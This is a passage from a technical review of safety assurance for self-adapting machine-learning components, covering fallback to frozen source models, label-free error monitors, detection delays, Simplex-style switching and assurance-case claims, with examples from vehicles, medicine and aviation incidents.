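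In the limiting case, the source model spreads its probability evenly over all the classes and R is 0. The anchor vanishes, the filter's weight becomes 1, and the training objective no longer contains the source model. The proof, which substitutes R = 0 into the formulas, shows that such a source stops influencing the objective, but not that the remaining objective produces an accurate model. It also doesn't cover resets, a separate safeguard that copies source parameters back into the adapted model.

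The gate did not reach this limit in practice. On the hardest level of CCC, H was about 0.74, the same uncertainty as a model that divides its probability evenly among 166 classes. R stayed between 0.18 and 0.37 and averaged 0.26. The paper describes this as a 3.8-fold weakening of the anchor, but the term in brackets partly offsets it. If the adapted model's entropy is 0.5, that term is at least 2, and the anchor keeps about half of its nominal strength.

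### What the tests found

RMemSafe builds on an earlier adaptation method, ROID. These are the error rates with ResNet-50 on CCC:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 62.83% | 74.35% | 98.67% |
| ROID | 47.61% | 54.24% | 86.07% |
| ROID with resets | 46.46% | 52.80% | 84.56% |
| RMemSafe without resets | 46.80% | 53.73% | 86.60% |
| RMemSafe with resets | 45.27% | 51.62% | 83.81% |

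On the hardest level, switching to the source model would have raised the error rate from about 84% to nearly 99%. Every adapted model was better than the source model, but none was good enough to rely on.

The gate contributed little to these results. Without resets, RMemSafe did slightly worse than ROID on the hardest level. With resets, it beat ROID by 1.05 points on average over the three levels, and the paper attributes only about 0.04 of those points to the gated terms. Most of the improvement came from combining the predictions for each image and its mirror image.

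Resets did harm with another classifier, ViT-B/16. On the hardest level, ROID's error rate was 75.98% without resets and 84.04% with them. RMemSafe's was 83.18% with resets and 76.42% when the researchers blocked resets whenever R was below 0.40. Error rates varied enormously between the nine test streams, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A reset copies back the source parameters, so it is a takeover by the source model, and here it may have increased the error.

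The researchers tested the gate more directly by damaging a source model. They added random noise to the weights of a ten-class image classifier until its accuracy on clean images fell to about 75%, 31% and 10%, the last of which is no better than guessing. They then ran both methods, with resets, from each damaged source. With corrupted images in random order, the results were:

| Source accuracy on clean images | Average R | Error, ROID | Error, RMemSafe |
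|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.90 | 17.85% | 17.09% |
| 31% | 0.88 | 19.93% | 18.81% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 27.32% | 25.80% |

RMemSafe's advantage over ROID grew as the source model got worse. With additional runs included in which similar images arrived together, ROID's error rose 1.13 times as fast as RMemSafe's.

However, this is weak evidence for the gate. R fell only from 0.90 to 0.82 as the source model degraded to guessing, so the gate removed less than a fifth of the anchor's strength. The paper describes the damaged models as uniformly confused, but an R of 0.82 means their entropy was only 18% of the maximum. The comparison also left RMemSafe's ungated parts on, and they may account for some of the advantage.

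### A source that is confidently wrong

The paper acknowledges that the gate cannot detect a source model that is wrong but confident. If the model puts 99% of its probability on one of 1,000 classes and spreads the rest evenly, R is 0.98 whether that class is right or wrong. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) makes the same objection to confidence and entropy in general, because they reflect "only the model's self-certainty".

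To test this case, the researchers shuffled the class labels on the source model's outputs, so its confidence stayed the same but its answers no longer had anything to do with the images. With ResNet-50, RMemSafe had an average error rate of 64.57%, compared with 64.74% for ROID with resets. With ViT-B/16, RMemSafe did worse, at 54.39% compared with 53.25%.

A source that had learned the wrong answers could do more damage, because the shuffling affected only the outputs the method uses to measure agreement and divergence. The anchor still pulled towards the original parameters, which were undamaged.

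### When the source model is the better one

An adapted model can also do worse than its source model. In Sójka and colleagues' tests on CCC, the source model classified 16.8% of images correctly, while Tent, after adapting for the whole stream, classified 1.2% correctly. Switching to the source model would have made the system fourteen times as accurate.

Adaptation can also hurt accuracy when the shift is mild. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared three adaptation methods with a source model on 75 combinations of corruption and severity. At the highest severity, Tent raised average accuracy from 56.49% to 81.42%. But each method was less accurate than the source model on six or seven combinations, mostly slight changes such as light fog or altered brightness, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate.

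A simple model by Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, shows why the size of the shift matters. Two equally common classes produce measurements scattered around −μ and +μ with standard deviation σ, and the source model separates them at zero. Now every measurement shifts by δ. The system can keep the old threshold, or move it to the average of n unlabelled measurements. Moving it removes the shift but adds sampling error. Jhawar and Wang prove that keeping the old threshold is better for shifts below a single critical size, and moving it is better above that size. For large n, the critical size is approximately

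√(μ² + σ²) / √n.

With μ = 2, σ = 1 and 100 measurements, it is about 0.22.

The average alone is not always enough to choose, though. In this example, an average of 0.4 could mean that every measurement has shifted by 0.4, or that none has shifted and the positive class now makes up 60% of cases. Moving the threshold to 0.4 helps in the first case but increases the error in the second, because the best threshold there has moved the other way.

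More detailed statistics could distinguish these two cases, but Jhawar and Wang also construct another pair of cases that no unlabelled data can distinguish. The inputs have identical distributions in both, and only their relation to the correct labels differs. In the first case, the source model's error rate is 56% and the adapted model's is 25%. In the second, the rates are 21% and 53%. If the two cases are equally likely, any rule that uses only the inputs will choose the worse model at least half the time.

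The order of the inputs can matter too. On a benchmark of corrupted photographs, Jhawar and Wang compared pairs of streams with the same images in different orders. The best choice among the source model and four adaptation methods changed in 157 of 270 pairs. On a second benchmark, a selector that used only eleven measures of how the source model's outputs varied over time made the best choice in 93.3% of cases. In a test with randomised streams of corrupted photographs, tracking changes over time no longer gave an advantage. A selection rule may therefore work only for the kinds of stream its developers tuned it on.

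### Where a takeover should lead

An alarm about the adapted model does not mean that the source model would do better. Designers have to choose between reverting to the source model, giving no answer, and putting the whole system into a safe state.

Reverting to the source model is defensible if that model is both better than the adapted model and good enough for the task. In Sójka and colleagues' example, the source model was better but was right only 16.8% of the time, which is rarely good enough. Engineers therefore need labelled tests of the source model under conditions similar to the current ones, and a way to recognise those conditions in operation. Reverting is most justified when adaptation has failed on fairly familiar inputs. Schirmer and colleagues, for instance, set Tent's learning rate too high, and it assigned every image to the same class even though the images were only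 mildly corrupted. If a severe shift might have caused the failure instead, the source model may have failed too.

Abstention means giving no answer and leaving the decision to a person or another component. It suits inputs that neither model can classify correctly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a vision system whose classes do not include dogs. The source model and the adapted model have the same classes, so switching between them cannot help.

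Abstention requires someone who has the capacity to take over the decision and can make it in time. A radiologist may be able to review a difficult scan later the same day, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control back to a driver can be hazardous when the driver must react quickly. If Wang and colleagues' system had sent its 130 rolled-back heart scans to specialists, they would have had to review 57% of all the scans. The rest of the system must also treat a missing answer as unknown. If a pedestrian detector abstains by returning an empty list, the planning software may plan as if the road were clear.

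A safe state is defensible if engineers can show that the system can reach it, and stay in it safely, without the failed model. Stopping may suit a slow warehouse robot, but Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking might not be safe for a car on a highway. Independent sensors such as laser scanners can help by detecting obstacles without identifying them. That is enough for a rule that stops the system before any obstacle, but not for one that depends on telling a pedestrian from a signpost.

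The alarm must also come early enough. At 20 metres per second, each second of detection delay adds at least 20 metres to the takeover distance if the vehicle doesn't slow down. A vehicle whose perception alarm needs several seconds of images may therefore have to drive more slowly whenever its perception model is adapting.

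## Detecting a failing adaptive model without labels

A monitor on a vehicle can measure speed and distance directly, but it cannot measure a classifier's error rate without correct labels. The classifier's confidence is easy to compute, but it is an unreliable substitute because methods such as Tent can raise it whether or not the answers are right.

### Why confidence is a poor trigger

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) illustrates the problem with a two-class example like Jhawar and Wang's. Measurements are centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary, at zero, classifies 84% of them correctly. Minimising entropy pushes the boundary away from zero until the classifier gives the same answer every time and is right only half the time. This happens even if the data have not changed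 since training. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would not detect the failure.

Schirmer and colleagues tested an alarm that used the average of the model's uncertainty estimates as the model's error rate. When they gradually added noise to photographs, the alarm missed the rise in error in all but one case. With one adaptation method, it raised a false alarm on ordinary photographs. On school portraits taken decades after the training data, it missed the rise in error with every method.

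An adaptation method called SAR uses the opposite warning sign, resetting the model to its source parameters when average entropy becomes too low. This can catch a collapse into one confident answer, but low entropy can also mean the model is doing well.

### Tracking the error rate with labels

The label-free monitors extend a label-based monitor from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). That monitor detects harmful changes in the data rather than all changes, because many don't reduce accuracy. In one test, a network trained on clean handwritten digits still worked on blurred digits and on digits with a zigzag drawn across them. It failed on digits that had been moved within the image, though people would find those the easiest of the three to read.

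The monitor tracks the running risk. If R₁ is the model's probability of error at step 1, R₂ at step 2 and so on, the running risk at step t is

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t.

The monitor records individual errors rather than these probabilities, so it has to allow for chance. An ordinary confidence interval does this for one check at a planned time. If the monitor checks after every image, each check is another opportunity for random errors to cause a false alarm. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary bound met its target of 10% false alarms for single checks, but the rate soon exceeded 10% under continuous checking.

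They therefore use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. Here each bound Lₜ is a lower limit on the running risk, and the probability that any of them is ever too high is at most α₁. From labelled data collected before deployment, the monitor also calculates an upper limit U on the source model's risk, which is too low with probability at most α₂. With a tolerance ε for acceptable deterioration, the monitor raises an alarm when

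Lₜ > U + ε.

If the running risk has stayed within the tolerance, the monitor can raise an alarm only if one of the two limits is wrong. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most α₁ + α₂, however long it runs.

The allowance for chance makes the alarm less sensitive. Suppose the source model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled images wrong and α₂ is 0.025. The usual formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a U of about 0.143. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm sounds only when the lower limit on the running risk passes 0.193, although the measured source risk plus the tolerance is 0.15.

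### Replacing labels with a proxy

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that needs no labels in service because it uses a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. The predictions were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, but the monitor only needs them to rank inputs roughly by error. It sets a threshold on predicted error above which actual errors are usually large, and tracks the share of inputs that exceed it.

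On more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, this threshold method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On census data from other US states and later years, the threshold method caught only 48% of harmful shifts, though any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful.

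The monitored model stayed fixed in these tests. If it had adapted, the second model would have been predicting the mistakes of an earlier version.

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor allows for a changing model. It needs no second model because it uses the adaptive model's own uncertainty, defined as 1 minus its highest class probability. This quantity is a loss proxy, something the monitor can compute without labels that tends to be higher when the model is wrong. The monitor flags an input when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold λ. Some flagged answers are right and some unflagged answers are wrong, so

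error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong.

Without labels, the monitor knows only the first of these three shares. It replaces the second with the share of labelled source images that the source model got right but the monitor would have flagged. It drops the third, which can only lower the estimate. The result is a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ share flagged in service − share flagged but right on source data.

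If the monitor flags 40% of inputs in service, and 6% of source images were flagged even though the model got them right, the error rate is at least 34%. The monitor averages this estimate over time, subtracts an allowance for chance and applies the same alarm rule as before.

The inequality assumes that, averaged over time, the share of predictions that are flagged but correct in service exceeds its value on source data by no more than the share of unflagged errors. Amoukou and colleagues need a stricter assumption, which allows no excess.

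The threshold also has to change with the model. Tent lowers the model's uncertainty on nearly every input, so a fixed threshold would gradually stop flagging mistakes. After each update, the monitor runs the new model on the labelled source images and chooses the threshold that detects its wrong answers with the highest F1 score, which balances missed errors against false flags.

Recalibration takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 calibration images and batches of 32, the model processes about 31 calibration images for every image it receives in service. Schirmer and colleagues found that 100 calibration images worked nearly as well, with a slight delay when the shift was gradual. They also suggest recalibrating less often.

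### How well the monitor worked

Schirmer and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.05 and the total false-alarm probability at 0.2, and used 1,000 labelled calibration images. They tested Tent and three other adaptation methods. On photographs with the most severe level of noise, the alarm sounded for every method in under 25 steps (batches of 32 images), or fewer than 800 images. It also sounded when error rose on the school portraits. It correctly did not sound on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images whose error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance.

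When noise increased gradually, the label-free limit closely followed the limit calculated with labels. Amoukou and colleagues' limit did much worse with adaptive models. With the same uncertainty measure, it failed to detect the severe noise for three of the five methods in an extended comparison.

The monitor also detected the collapse that Schirmer and colleagues induced in Tent by raising its learning rate, even with a looser tolerance of 0.2. It could have missed the collapse, because it relies on the collapsed model's outputs. Recalibration probably explains why it succeeded. A model that gives the same answer to every input is also wrong on nearly all the labelled source images, so the best threshold flags almost every input. A model that still did well on the source images and failed only on new ones would be harder to detect.

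Uncertainty failed as a proxy for error in methods that adapt only a classifier's last layer. These methods rescale the layer at every step, which initially makes the model almost equally uncertain about every input. The monitor could therefore no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and it missed severe shifts. The distance between each input's features and the nearest class's typical features worked better. Schirmer and colleagues could see the problem because they had labels. An operator without labels would have seen only that the alarm had not gone off.

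### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms. At the settings Schirmer and colleagues used, it allows them in up to one in five healthy deployments. It does not limit missed or late alarms, so a monitor that never sounded an alarm would satisfy it.

The assumption, too, protects only against false alarms. Suppose an adapted model gets 60% of its answers wrong and is highly confident in all of them. The monitor flags nothing, so its lower limit on the error rate is zero or less. The assumption still holds comfortably because confident errors make its inequality easier to satisfy, so the guarantee remains valid even though the monitor misses the failure.

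Nobody can check the assumption in service without labels. In the tests it held most of the time, with slight violations early in the satellite images. It failed persistently only for the unadapted source model under severe noise. The recalibration step changes the threshold only when the model changes, so it cannot correct for the shift in that case. A system that switches to its source model therefore cannot rely on the same monitor after the switch.

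The alarm is also not enough to justify switching back to the source model. It compares the adapted model's errors on current data with the source model's errors on source data, so it does not show whether the source model would do better on current data.

In the test with gradually increasing noise, both models eventually exceeded the limit, but the source model did so earlier. Because Tent delayed the failure, switching back to the source model when Tent's alarm sounded would have worsened performance. Schirmer and colleagues' algorithm ends adaptation at the alarm. They leave open whether the operator should then reset the model or take it offline for retraining.

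### How a good record delays the alarm

The running risk averages over the model's whole time in service, so a long period of good performance can hide a sudden failure. Suppose the error rate is 0.10 for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 0.60, and the limit is 0.15. Ignoring statistical error, the running risk n steps after the jump is

(1,000 × 0.10 + 0.60n) / (1,000 + n).

This first exceeds 0.15 when n is 112. If the jump comes after 10,000 steps, the alarm comes 1,112 steps later. In general, the delay is the length of the good period multiplied by the ratio (limit − old risk) / (new risk − limit). Here that ratio is one ninth.

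A vehicle that processes ten images a second and travels at 20 metres per second covers 224 metres in 112 steps, or about 11 seconds. During the longer delay, which lasts nearly two minutes, it covers 2.2 kilometres. Both distances exceed the takeover distances calculated for braking, which were tens of metres.

The detection in under 25 steps was a favourable case because the severe noise was present from the start, so the monitor had no earlier record of good performance to outweigh. If the model collapsed after prolonged adaptation, the monitor would have such a record to outweigh.

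A shorter memory removes this dependence. If the monitor averages only the last 200 steps, it crosses the limit 21 steps after the jump, however long the model has been in service:

| | Risk rises to 0.20 | Risk rises to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Running risk, after 1,000 good steps | 1,001 steps | 112 steps |
| Running risk, after 10,000 good steps | 10,001 steps | 1,112 steps |
| Average of last 200 steps | 101 steps | 21 steps |

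The drawback is more false alarms. With one labelled answer per step, a healthy model with an error rate of 0.10 has about a 1% chance of making more than 30 errors in 200 steps, which would put its average error above 0.15. Over 100 separate windows of this length, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%. A wider allowance for chance reduces false alarms, but the monitor then responds only to a larger or longer rise in risk.

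Restarting the test after each return of control also increases the overall chance of a false alarm. If ten restarts each have a false-alarm probability of 0.2 and are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 89%. To keep the overall probability at or below 0.2, the designer could limit each restart to 0.02.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more systematic version, which starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does. It will eventually raise a false alarm, but the average time until then is guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ. With δ at 0.2, the guaranteed average is only five steps. A vehicle that processes ten images a second would need a δ of about one in 864,000 to guarantee an average of a day. Each test would then need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

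The delay then depends on how bad the failure is. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method whose expected delay is inversely related to the increase in risk, so larger failures trigger the alarm sooner. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their own delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, and suggest this weaker kind of guarantee as a remedy. It seems the better choice for a component with a tolerable fallback, because a false alarm only reduces performance somewhat, while a late one may leave the system unable to recover.

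### Betting against the model

Bar and colleagues test for change by betting. Before deployment, they record how the source model's entropy varies on source data. In service, they convert each new entropy value into its rank u among those records, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, after each input, multiplies it by

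1 + b(u − 0.5),

where b is a bet between −2 and 2 that the monitor chose before seeing the input. With b at 1, a rank of 0.9 turns one unit into 1.4, and a rank of 0.1 turns it into 0.6. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore strong evidence of change, and the monitor learns from past inputs how to bet so that it gets there quickly.

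The method uses the same bets to adapt the model. It adjusts the model until its entropies resemble those of the source model on source data, rather than making them as low as possible. This avoids the collapse in the two-class example. On severely corrupted photographs, the method raised one classifier's average accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, while Tent reached 62.21%.

The bets can raise false alarms about failure, though, because they detect changes in entropy, which may be harmless. Bar and colleagues note that a change in how common each class is could trigger needless adaptation. The bets can also miss a real failure. The method adjusts the model until the entropies look normal, and as it succeeds, the evidence of change stops growing, even though the model's answers may be wrong.

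*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines models that adapt using the same errors that feed the alarm. The models forecast the next 96 values of quantities such as electricity use, and the true values arrive later. The researchers tested a related betting method that should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. On the original data, it raised an alarm in all 180 runs.

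Much of the trouble came from overlap between forecasts. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, so one unusual value affects many scores in a row. The betting test assumes that every order of the scores is equally likely, and overlap breaks that assumption. In simulations without real change, overlap alone raised the number of alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee requires independent inputs, which a camera on a moving vehicle may not provide because successive video frames also overlap heavily.

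Adaptation also hid real changes from the detector. When Han and colleagues inserted a lasting change, the adapted model's errors soon returned to normal, while the frozen model's error scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen model, but in none when it monitored the adapted model.

This is a good reason to keep the frozen model running. Its alarm shows that conditions have changed and that the frozen model is now performing poorly, which is a reason to distrust it as a fallback, but does not show that the adapted model has failed. Overall, however, the adapted model did worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons that used feedback a deployed system could obtain.

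Each alarm reset part of the adaptive component's internal state, and this reset itself caused failures. With immediate feedback, errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs. When Han and colleagues removed the reset, this happened in one run. With delayed feedback, the reset made almost no difference to the number of such runs. Still, a designer who tests only the detector could miss failures caused by the response to an alarm.

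### Estimating accuracy and buying a few labels

Another approach estimates the error rate from disagreement between predictions. Schirmer and colleagues describe AETTA, which randomly switches off parts of the adapted network several times and compares the resulting predictions. If the network's confidence matches its accuracy, the rate of disagreement equals the error rate. Because the method produces an error estimate rather than an alarm, a designer could try to compare estimates for the adapted and source models before switching. But it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, and adaptation tends to break the match between confidence and accuracy. Simple disagreement also fails after a collapse, because a network that gives the same answer for every input shows no disagreement even when that answer is wrong.

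A few true labels give much firmer evidence. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use another model to guess labels for most inputs and obtain true labels for a few. If the error rate estimated from the guessed labels is 20%, but that kind of estimate is 8 points too low on the inputs with true labels, the corrected estimate is 28%. On average this correction removes the bias however poor the guesses are, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer depends on an assumption about the proxy.

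In their main test, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones while noise gradually increased. The average alarm times, with a false-alarm limit of 0.25, were:

| Monitor | Alarm | Delay after risk passed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True and guessed labels | about step 760 | about 160 steps |
| True labels only | about step 800 | about 200 steps |
| No labels (Schirmer and colleagues' method) | none during the test | – |

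The monitored model did not adapt, which puts Schirmer and colleagues' method at a disadvantage because its recalibration relies on updates. Zhang and colleagues leave combining their method with test-time adaptation to future work. The guesses shortened the delay by only 40 steps, and most of the delay remained even with a true label at every step.

Better guesses at the labels bring the alarm somewhat sooner. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest.

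For a hospital that adapts a scan-reading model, having specialists label one scan in 16 may be feasible. The labelled scans must be a random sample, because labelling only the difficult ones would distort the estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor also accepts labels that arrive late, in batches. With an adaptive model, late labels measure the accuracy of the version that made the predictions, so the operator must store each prediction when the model makes it. An alarm a week later may concern a version that updates have since replaced.

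### Testing updates and monitoring the fallback

A system can test each update before using it, which can catch a bad update before it causes errors. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that estimate radio channels. Adaptation without labels did not improve accuracy in any run, and after 200 steps it had multiplied the error by 1.2 to 5.4. An acceptance test rejected 91 of 147 attempted updates. Combined with a method that selected a suitable set of stored parameters, the test kept performance within 0.4 decibels of using the stored parameters alone.

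Rejecting a bad update avoids detection delay, but the test must run in time. On an ordinary processor, monitoring took 5.6 milliseconds for each 0.5-millisecond time slot. The paper relies on projected timings for faster hardware.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) presents a monitor that also adapts: it predicts when a robot will fail at a task and keeps learning after deployment. In simulation, it raised early alarms on 48% of failing attempts in one set of tasks, compared with 39% for a frozen monitor, and it raised fewer early false alarms. "Early" means before the shortest time in which the robot had completed the task, so an early alarm may still come too late for a fallback to recover. False alarms on successful attempts stayed between 8% and 9% in most conditions but rose to between 19% and 37% when several changes occurred together. An assurance case that used such a monitor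 would have to justify both the adapting model and the adapting monitor.

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train a separate, fixed monitor on deliberately degraded data. They add haze and blur in many combinations to a road-sign classifier's test images and measure the classifier's accuracy on each combination. The monitor then learns to recognise from an image which accuracy band the conditions fall into. In their example, the vehicle drives normally above 70% accuracy, slows down between 70% and 40%, and stops or hands over control below 40%.

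Such a monitor works poorly for an adaptive classifier because each update makes the monitor's accuracy measurements out of date. They remain valid for the source model, which does not change. The monitor could therefore estimate how well the source model would do now, which Schirmer and colleagues' alarm does not. When the alarm sounded, the system could use that estimate to choose between reverting to the source model, abstaining and moving to a safe state. The estimate would be reliable only for the kinds of degradation that engineers had simulated.

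## Building the assurance case, claim by claim

Rushby proposes that the assurance case for an adaptive component assess safety rather than the correctness of what the component learns. Engineers list the hazards that the adaptive software could introduce, then show how the system controls each one. Rushby explains that trying to show correctness fails under DO-178B, the main guideline for approving airborne software when he wrote in 2009. Under DO-178B, developers should specify the software's behaviour completely and then verify it, but an adaptive controller learns part of its behaviour in flight.

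For a component with a frozen fallback, this argument needs six claims. Together they should establish that the system is acceptably safe whatever parameters the component reaches.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope covers every hazard | A hazard analysis that ties each hazard to a limit on something the system measures | An accident inside the envelope |
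| The monitor detects every approach to the edge in time | A proof covering all possible commands, with measured delays and sensor errors | A stronger disturbance, longer delay or larger sensor error than the proof allows |
| The switch works | A proof of the switching logic, timing analysis and tests with deliberate faults | A takeover command that never reaches the actuators |
| The fallback is safe from every takeover state | A proof for the recoverable set, and tests on the real plant | A change in the plant or its surroundings |
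| Adaptation cannot alter the monitor, switch or fallback | Separate memory and processor time, and regular checks that stored parameters are unchanged | Any path by which learned values reach these parts |
| Takeovers are rare enough to tolerate | The rate and cost of takeovers in realistic trials | A rate that rises as the component learns |

### Weak points in the claims

A proof about the monitor doesn't cover hazards that the envelope leaves out. Cai and colleagues' simulated robot hit an obstacle even though its safety theorem held, because the theorem covered only speed and body height. Some requirements are also hard to express as an envelope. Rushby (2008) explains in *Runtime Certification* that monitoring can enforce that something bad never happens, but not that something good eventually does. He suggests adding a deadline, such as requiring fuel pumps to run at least once an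 hour. An artificial pancreas could similarly limit how long a patient goes without insulin, but a fallback that only turns the pump off would break that limit.

The claims about detection and recovery both depend on the plant model. In the braking example, one wrong deceleration figure invalidated both claims on the wet road.

A switch may go unused for months, so a fault in it can stay hidden. Engineers can check for such faults by triggering a takeover whenever it is harmless, for instance while a vehicle is parked.

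Adaptation can affect the protective parts even if the component cannot write to their memory. For example, Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm recalibrates its threshold with the adapted model, so an update to the model also changes the monitor.

To judge whether takeovers are tolerable, engineers have to weigh the monitor's benefits against its drawbacks. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much availability the system loses. Engineers need the correct answers to calculate all three measures, so they can do so in trials but not in unlabelled operation.

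A takeover rate measured in trials may also change as the component learns. Instead of relying on this rate to predict future takeovers, a designer can set a rule that, for example, leaves the fallback in charge after three takeovers in an hour. This caps the rate, but the system must be able to tolerate a long period under the fallback.

### Finding the hidden assumptions

Engineers can defend only the assumptions they know about. Rushby shows how software can help find the others, using the example of a self-checking pair. Two controllers receive the same data, and a checker raises a fault flag if their outputs ever differ. He described this design to a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated claim. Whenever it found a way for an error to get through without a flag, he added an assumption that ruled it out and ran the search again.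 He needed three assumptions:

- When both controllers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- When the controllers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- When both controllers receive the same input, it is the correct input.

With all three assumptions, the program proved that the pair either gives the correct output or raises the flag, but it found a failure when any one of them was removed. He discovered the last two only after adding the mechanism that distributes sensor data to the controllers, a mechanism engineers often treat as too simple to fail in complicated ways.

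A Simplex monitor checks the plant's state instead of comparing outputs, so only the assumption about correct input carries over directly. That assumption matters because the monitor, fallback and adaptive component may share sensors. If a shared laser scanner misses a glass door, all three will treat the path as clear.

For a classifier with a source model, the assumption about faulty outputs is the weakest. A monitor that compares the classifier's answers with the source model's works as a self-checking pair, so it raises no alarm when both give the same wrong answer. Models trained on the same data are likely to do this often.

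### Turning assumptions into monitors

Once engineers have written down an assumption, the system may be able to check it during operation. Rushby proposes deriving such monitors from the assurance case. The braking vehicle, for example, could compare its measured deceleration with the assumed 5 m/s² whenever it brakes hard.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, turn the idea into a procedure. For each claim, engineers ask what could show it to be false in service, what they would have to measure to find out, and what value should trigger a response. In an example about a vehicle's object detector, one possible challenge is that its performance falls short of the safety requirement, which engineers could detect by counting missed objects across the fleet. Another is that the detector has changed since deployment, which is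 true of a self-adapting detector from its first update.

Some assumptions are very hard to monitor. Rushby cites a 2005 incident with a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia. A unit that measured the aircraft's motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its software assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. Checking that assumption would have required a reliable way to identify faulty accelerometers, which is the hard part of the original problem.

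### Switching to the adaptive component in an emergency

Rushby proposed reversing the Simplex switch. A conventional controller flies the aircraft, and a monitor switches to the adaptive controller when the assumptions behind conventional control fail. He thought a passenger aircraft with safety-critical functions that adapt all the time would be especially hard to certify. A regulator might be more willing to accept adaptation on a damaged aircraft that would otherwise crash, but would then worry about what activates it.

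The two designs can respond to the same damage in opposite ways. If a tail surface jams, the monitor he proposes gives control to the adaptive component because the conventional controller's assumptions no longer hold. A Simplex monitor might instead switch from the adaptive component to a fallback whose proof relies on those same assumptions. A Simplex design for damaged aircraft therefore needs either a fallback verified for the damage or an assurance case that excludes that damage.

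### When protection intervenes wrongly

On May 12, 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went out of control at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolling to extreme angles and falling more than 3,000 feet. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the NTSB, the US air accident investigator, describes how a protective feature made the emergency worse. The computers behind the pilots' electronic displays checked the flight data for implausibly fast changes. The aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which exceeded the limit, so the computers reset themselves to test for bad data.

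The captain said the main displays disappeared for two to three seconds. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". Rushby writes that the crew lost all their instruments, but the NTSB reports in its letter that standby indicators for attitude, airspeed and altitude remained.

The monitor had worked as specified, but *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes the problem to the property it checked. A high roll rate was a poor sign of bad data because a real loss of control also causes it. Proving that a monitor implements its rule correctly does not show that the rule identifies real danger.

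An adaptive component makes such a mistake more likely, because a damaged system may need commands that would seem unsafe in a healthy one. In simulations of the largest failures, for example, the F-15's floating limiter sometimes disengaged the neural networks too early.

How rare wrongful takeovers must be depends on how much harm they do. Suppose an adaptive component would cause one accident every 10,000 hours without protection, and the monitor prevents 99.9% of these accidents. The failures it misses then cause one accident every 10 million hours. If the monitor also triggers a needless emergency stop every 100 hours, and one stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, wrongful takeovers cause one accident every 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the rate from missed failures.

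### A channel that may be perfect

An assessor will never be certain of all six claims and has to combine the remaining doubts. Even for two ordinary protection systems, multiplying their failure probabilities usually underestimates how often both fail together, because situations that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. For example, if each system fails on one demand in 1,000 (a demand is a situation that requires protection), multiplying gives an estimate of one joint failure in a million demands, which is usually too low.

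Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication does work when one channel is "possibly perfect", meaning simple enough that it may contain no faults. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two independent reactor shutdown systems. One used about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The other was hard-wired and much simpler.

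Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
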